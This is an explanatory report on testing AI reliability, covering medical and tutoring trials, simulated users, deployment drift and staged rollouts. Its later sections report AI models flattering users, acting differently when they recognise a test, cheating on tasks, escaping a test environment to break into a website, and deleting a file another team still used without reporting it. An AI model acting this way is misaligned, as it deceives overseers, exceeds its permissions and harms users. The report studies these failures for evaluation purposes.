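The document-editing test in DELEGATE-52 has no human user, and in τ-bench a language model simulates the customer. A real user has to decide what to tell the system and how much of its answer to believe. Researchers can measure the effect of those decisions by comparing the results of the system alone, people using it, and people working without it.

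### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues made that comparison for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache, which could be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

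The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, in groups that resembled the national population, and randomly gave each person one of three models or none. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which produced 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

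| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

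The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people with a model. This implies that at most about 48% of the control group succeeded. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all groups, about 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

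### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened before the model could give useful advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would normally ask, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Most medical benchmarks start with a case that somebody has already organized, so a high score isn't evidence that a model can get the facts from a patient.

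The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The largest loss came when participants chose their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

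The scoring probably exaggerates this last loss a little. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and participants listed fewer conditions than the models suggested.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

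The researchers then had language models play the patients in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten conversations or none.

The simulation overestimated success, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios people find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on the course of action in one scenario than in another, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated.

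The trial has several limits. Participants were acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which an internet search may work unusually well. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old.

### Does the gap persist with newer models?

More recent medical trials suggest that giving the chatbot better instructions can recover some of the information that users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google symptom checker. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final diagnosis. The researchers checked the results against diagnoses that some users had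 received from health professionals, and found that the versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version.

In that comparison, Breda and colleagues scored only the system's list of five possible diagnoses. They did not score what users concluded from the list or did next, and in the UK trial, accuracy fell the most at that later stage.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, did ask users. In this trial, also by Google, 802 US adults used one of several chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. The chatbots all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. Among people whose chatbot led them through a fixed series of steps, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those whose chatbot had minimal instructions. Doctors who read the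 conversations also preferred the structured version.

However, the doctors' ratings and the users' ratings of the same conversations weren't significantly correlated, so a developer who relies on only one group's ratings could miss what the other group thinks. Users who felt prepared may not have had better appointments. Survey answers covered only 460 of the 866 conversations, so people who found the chatbot useless may be underrepresented.

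In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview real patients before urgent care appointments. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. But the study had no control group, so it can't show whether the patients benefited.

Medical training seems to help people use the answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But people with medical training can still believe wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model, without being warned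 that it was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

None of these trials repeats the UK comparison with a leading model from late 2026. The gap may well have narrowed, because newer models know more and can ask better questions, but the trials don't show by how much.

### What students learn from AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors include newer models, and their measure is stricter because students usually take the final test without the AI. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. Between two tests, each participant spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos.

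Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor (90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more). That whole interval is within the 4.09-point difference that the researchers had decided to treat as equivalent. The result held for mathematics, but they couldn't establish equivalence on the verbal questions alone.

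More expensive models didn't necessarily teach better. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gain as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. Students had to stay for the full session, and Northcutt and colleagues excluded those who made little effort or often switched to other browser tabs. Ordinary classrooms include such students, and an AI tutor may do less for them.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in ordinary classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers planned lessons in which students worked with Gemini in pairs before the teacher led a discussion. After eight weeks, these students scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than students in other classes, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488.

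The benefit also varied widely around the average. It grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a student started ahead, so a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while one who started one below would gain only about 0.06. Teachers and classmates also contributed to the lessons, so the result can't be credited to the model alone.

Students may not use a tutor much even when they have one. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed remedial mathematics classes in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Classes that used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year than the others. Earlier research had found similar gains from Khan Academy without the AI.

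Nearly all the students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions that included a mistake. A better model would have made little difference to students who didn't write to it. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found better results. AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The effect of an AI tutor therefore seems to depend heavily on how teachers set it up and how students use it, and a developer can't fully test either before release.

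### Simulated customers and real ones

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so τ-bench and many other agent benchmarks use simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play τ-bench's customers instead. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, and GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

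The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It appeared to perform better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users than with people. These simulated users were more patient and tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a real customer might just ask for help with a return. 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

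Zhou and colleagues turned such differences into a score. If a behaviour has the value M for the model and H for people,

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H).

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. The overall index averages six scores. Four cover kinds of behaviour, one measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and one measures how closely simulated users' ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some habits improved but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

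People also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring script. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the script marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Either judgment can be wrong, because the script's answer key contains some errors, and a customer who can't see the database may be satisfied with a refund that the agent recorded incorrectly.

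In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied whether simulated users represent everyone equally well. They first changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two laboratories using different customer models could therefore publish scores about nine points apart for the same agent on the same tasks.

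They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With simulated customers, the agent's success rates at the six levels were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, an average of 50%. With Americans, its average was 45.2%, only 4.8 points lower, but the typical gap at a single level was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

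Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. The researchers picked them because the agent had failed them in all five runs, and it would have done better on some of those tasks in another five, even with the same simulated customer.

The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. The difference between dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The simulation was also less accurate for AAVE speakers, so a company that tested only with simulated customers wouldn't see that its agent served some people much worse.

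### When is a simulation good enough?

A simulation is good enough for a decision if tests with real people would lead to the same decision. Simulated customers can show a developer whether an update has broken the refund tool, because a broken tool will fail no matter who asks for the refund. They can also narrow down a long list of agents, provided that real people then test the best ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard ones. If the agents rank in the same order as in the simulation, the developer has some reason to trust the simulation for ranking. The people should resemble the product's users, and the developer needs to repeat the check for each kind of work. The medical simulation would fail this check because it couldn't show which scenarios people found hard.

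Estimating a success rate requires more people. A company needs about 360 independent conversations to measure a rate near 63.6% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs that many for each group of customers it wants to report on separately.

Simulations are a weaker guide to what people will notice. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried methods that raise models' scores on written tests of understanding what others think and feel. The methods did not significantly improve results in simulated conversations about coding and mathematics. They improved GPT-4o's scores in simulated counselling, but when 100 people compared versions of the model in their own conversations, the gains were often too small to notice.

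### More work or more results?

Companies often judge AI by how much more their staff produce, since they can count that automatically, but the result depends on what they count. Suppose a software company gives its programmers an AI tool. The amount of code they write triples, the number of releases rises by a third and downloads stay the same. Each release now involves more than twice as much code as before. The company would conclude that the tool had tripled output if it counted code, but that it had achieved nothing if it counted downloads.

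The extra code isn't necessarily wasted, because programmers may be putting more into each release. But people also have to decide what to build, then review and test the code before releasing it, and AI may not have sped up those steps as much.

The company could instead count pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and the share of them that it later reverts, or undoes. If pull requests double and the share reverted doesn't rise, that is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because it includes a check on quality. But if the share stays the same, the number of reverted changes doubles too. Developers with a target to meet can also split one change into two to raise the count.

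| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | How much code programmers produce | Whether anyone needs the code |
| Pull requests | Pieces of work that developers consider ready to propose | Their size and value |
| Share of changes reverted | Mistakes that somebody noticed and undid | Undiscovered faults, and those that a later change repaired |
| Releases | Work that reached users | Whether users wanted it |
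| Downloads | Interest from users | Whether the software helped them |

Activity and outcomes can move in opposite directions. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students and gave some of them an AI tutor during mathematics practice. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. A test a week later suggested that they had learned slightly more, mainly when the tutor was part of a programme that required them to master each exercise, though the evidence was only marginally significant. A school that counted completed questions would have concluded that the tutor was holding students back.

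Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues that had the opposite result. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, but then did worse on an exam they took without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm.

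## Do results from before release hold afterwards?

An AI system may perform differently in use than it did in testing, even if a company tested it on the company's own work, with its own staff, and counted the results that matter to it. The developer may change the system after the test, people may use it in ways that nobody tested, and the model may have behaved better than usual because it recognised that it was being tested.

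### How a product changes under the same name

Drift is a change over time in how a deployed system performs, whether announced or not. A developer can keep a product's name while swapping in a newly trained version of the model, rewriting its standing instructions, shortening its default reasoning or moving requests to different hardware. Business customers can often ask for a dated version, called a snapshot, which keeps the trained network the same until the developer retires it. People who use a chatbot's app usually get whichever version the developer currently serves.

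When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. This automatic switching broke for part of the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result, although neither model had changed.

The best-known early evidence of drift is a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

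Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton reliability framework, objected to the scoring. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. Between versions, the model seemed to have switched from one habit to the other. In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the scoring script tried to run as part of the program. The script never checked whether the code itself was correct.

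Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The programming result is weak evidence about GPT-4's ability, but a company's software would have stopped working in June if it ran the answers directly.

### Anthropic's three bugs

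Faults in the software and hardware that serve a model can lower quality even if the model stays the same, so a snapshot doesn't protect users from them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains three bugs that overlapped for part of that summer. Anthropic ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aimed for the same quality on all of them.

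The earliest bug began on 5 August. It sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens, where the answers were worse. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The bug barely affected customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon's, where it misdirected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

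On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty setting on its servers that use Google chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The remaining bug came from an attempted repair. A large model runs on many chips, and the software has to compare results from all of them to find the most likely next tokens. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so parts of the system could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut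 for finding the top tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending partly on how many requests the server was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It didn't estimate what share of requests either of the two later bugs affected. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problems as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

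Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers spot-check the change and tries it on a small group. None of this revealed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and could still pass a test after choosing a bad token. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on evaluations whose scores vary a good deal by chance. Privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the complaints didn't point to one cause because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms.

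The misdirected requests would have been hard to detect even with a better benchmark. Suppose Claude normally completes 90% of tasks, and every request sent to the wrong server fails. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall success rate falls only to 89.28%. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server would show no drop. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

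A fault in a safety filter can last much longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's post about the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The discovery made Anthropic's past rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. Users who complain about worse answers have little reason to complain when a filter fails to block something.

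### How many runs it takes to confirm a decline

Suppose a user suspects that an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 87%. The number of runs needed in each period, before and after the suspected change, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. With 0.90 and 0.87, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2031 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 runs in each period.

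| Fall in success rate | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | About 60 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 90% to 87% | About 1,770 |
| 90% to 89.28% | About 28,000 |

Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day and checks every result would need almost three months of records from before the change and the same amount from after it. Few people keep such records, because they don't know they will need them. A user who compared only 50 runs from each period would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no fall, or even an improvement.

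The formula also assumes the mix of tasks stays the same. But people often give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, which lowers its success rate even if the system hasn't changed. Repeating the same tasks in both periods removes that problem and usually reduces the number of runs needed.

### Were the people who complained right?

Some complaints are inevitable even when a system is stable. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a person who gives it 20 tasks a week can expect two failures, but has about a 4% chance of five or more. Among a million such users, around 43,000 would have at least five failures in a given week, and some would post about it. Anthropic found that early user complaints in August 2025 were hard to tell apart from this normal variation.

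Those reports were right, though, and Anthropic's benchmarks had missed what its users noticed. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, which would rule out a deliberate cut to save money. Outsiders can't easily check that, but the bugs are enough to explain a decline.

In late 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving work unfinished. OpenAI replied in December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, so a new version probably didn't cause any sudden decline in the following weeks. It still released a version in January 2024 that was meant to reduce the problem. A popular theory was that the model did less work in December because its training data showed people slowing down before the holidays. One developer's experiment seemed to support this, but another developer couldn't reproduce the result.

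A specific symptom is much better evidence of a fault than a general impression. A user who finds a Thai word in the middle of an English answer doesn't need 1,770 runs to know that something is wrong, because a working system would almost never produce one. A user who feels that the answers have become slightly less clever may be right, but can't tell from that impression alone.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

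A system can also disappoint after release because the tests didn't cover what people use it for. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in standard tests, and real users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the favourable results.

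Training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it believed that this weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. People often like answers that agree with them. Using real customers in the trial didn't help, because the trial also mainly showed which version people preferred.

OpenAI also wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. The operational profile, the mix of tasks that people use the system for, had changed, and OpenAI's tests didn't reflect the change. Flattery can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

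### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI published a statement about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

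A test with one message and one answer can't detect this. Even if the risk were the same with each message, it would add up over a long conversation, as errors do over a long task. OpenAI described a worse problem, in which the risk grows with each message.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) test models in six-turn conversations. They point out that some harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a lonely person to depend on the chatbot, becomes a concern only when repeated, and that other behaviour appears only after several turns. One language model plays a teenage or adult user, and another judges the conversation on one of 809 measures. Some measures cover helpful behaviour, such as guiding a student towards a solution, and others cover harmful behaviour, such as doing the student's work without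 explaining it.

Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models passed 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviour but only 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour. Human experts reviewed some of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's 83.3% of the time, compared with about half the time by chance.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed each scenario to provoke a particular fault, and the simulated users put pressure on the model, so these figures don't mean that chatbots harm people in nearly half of their conversations. The overall percentages count one verdict per conversation, so they also don't show whether a model started well and then got worse. A fair test of OpenAI's statement would put the same request at the beginning of some conversations and after hundreds of messages in others. Six turns are better than one but too few for that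 test.

### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Developers now report how often this happens, and the share is much higher when the test looks more artificial. For GPT-6 Astra, it was about one in ten in OpenAI's simulation of real coding work and close to half in Apollo Research's artificial scenario. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

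Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Then

actual rate of misbehaviour = measured rate ÷ (1 − a).

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its actual rate of misbehaviour is double the measured rate if it recognises half its tests, and 100 times the measured rate if it recognises 99% of them. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the reported share of recognised tests may be too low, and nobody knows by how much. Some models may instead misbehave more in tests because they expect no real consequences, and the measured rate would then be too high.

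Tests built from real traffic, like OpenAI's coding simulation, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites results that OpenAI published in June 2026 for a method of this kind, based on about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI used it to predict how often a model would show various behaviours after release, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. So if OpenAI predicted a behaviour in 10 of every 100,000 messages, there was about an even chance that the real figure was between 7 and 15.

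That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a common problem. But the method can't measure problems rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a problem at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. Past conversations also can't include new uses that people find for a model after its release, as when they began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. And a model that works with tools may still detect that the tool responses are simulated, which could explain why GPT-6 Astra suspected a test more often in OpenAI's coding simulation than in real use.

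### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most public evidence about safety comes from developers, so outside checks are valuable even when limited. In its August report, which covers February to July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the new rating for METR, the organisation that measures time horizons.

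Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring seem weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

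A finding that a system is safe mainly because it lacks some ability may not hold for the next, more capable version. By October, when METR published the review, Epoch AI had already tested Claude Fable 5.1 on its own staff's work. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

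METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it found that those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had greater access, but the public can't see most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgment of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

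### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the job properly. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

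Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of the scenarios. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of files that programmers use to build software. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

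GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a company that switched between Google's models could see a large change in behaviour from that switch alone.

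Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Fable 5.2's 4.1% could come from one serious weakness or from occasional cheating in many scenarios, and a customer would need the results for each scenario to know which. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to score 62.8%.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train a model on them. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, which could partly explain a low score. Gray Swan also isn't fully independent of developers, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra used its results on prompt injection. But it ran the same test on every developer's models, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance.

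An agent that often cheats may have earned some of its benchmark scores that way, and those scores wouldn't carry over to a customer's work. In an extreme case in July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Reports from users show a wider range of problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, from sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and each report could fit more than one. It labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking. It rated 40.7% of the incidents as doing no real damage, 17.1%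 as hard to recover from and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm.

Nobody has verified these accounts, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary edit. The collection also can't provide a failure rate, because it doesn't include tasks that went well. It can still help a company decide what to test for. A company that tested an agent only for cheating would miss many of these complaints, including the largest group, which is about agents that did more than anyone had asked.

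## How can reliability be tested in deployment?

Unlike someone who collects public complaints, a company that uses an AI system can count the system's successes as well as its failures. The company can also limit harm by giving the system more freedom only as its record grows. It usually first tests the system on a realistic sample of past work, then runs it alongside staff, releases it to a few users and audits a sample of live cases. The company also decides in advance what results would make it halt the system, and investigates whatever goes wrong.

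A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 follows much of this sequence. An app from the start-up Nolla Health examines photographs of an adult's face, asks about the person's health and prescribes creams or gels for acne that isn't severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that this stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. In the third stage, a physician checks a sample each week.

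The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter process. Two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases in which physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no "hard stops". A hard stop is a rule that makes the system refuse a case or pass it to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant. Later, auditors must check at least 10% of cases every month.

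### Past cases and parallel runs

Testers can sample past requests in the proportions in which they normally arrive, which Musa calls the operational profile, and compare the system's decisions with the correct ones. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. A test on past requests finds common faults without putting anyone at risk. But it can't include people who wouldn't have asked for help before, and a $4.99 subscription may attract many patients who have never seen a dermatologist.

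A sample that matches the real mix of applicants also contains few unusual cases. If 2% of Nolla's applicants are pregnant, a sample of 100 will include two pregnant women on average, and about 13% of such samples will include none. A record of no missed hard stops would mean little, because the system would have had almost no chance to miss one. Testers can instead run several hundred such cases separately, then weight them at their true 2% when calculating the overall failure rate.

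Utah has already changed a rule that had a similar weakness. Another company, Doctronic, has used AI to renew existing prescriptions in the state since January. The system can renew prescriptions for 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The original agreement allowed lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before supervision of that group can be reduced.

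In a parallel run, the system receives live requests and records what it would do, but a person makes the actual decision without seeing the system's. This can reveal missing data, unfamiliar wording and disagreements with experienced staff before they affect anyone. It works well for a single decision, such as which cream to prescribe, and less well for a conversation. If an airline employee asks a customer a different question from the one the system would have asked, the customer's reply and the rest of the conversation don't show how the system would have done.

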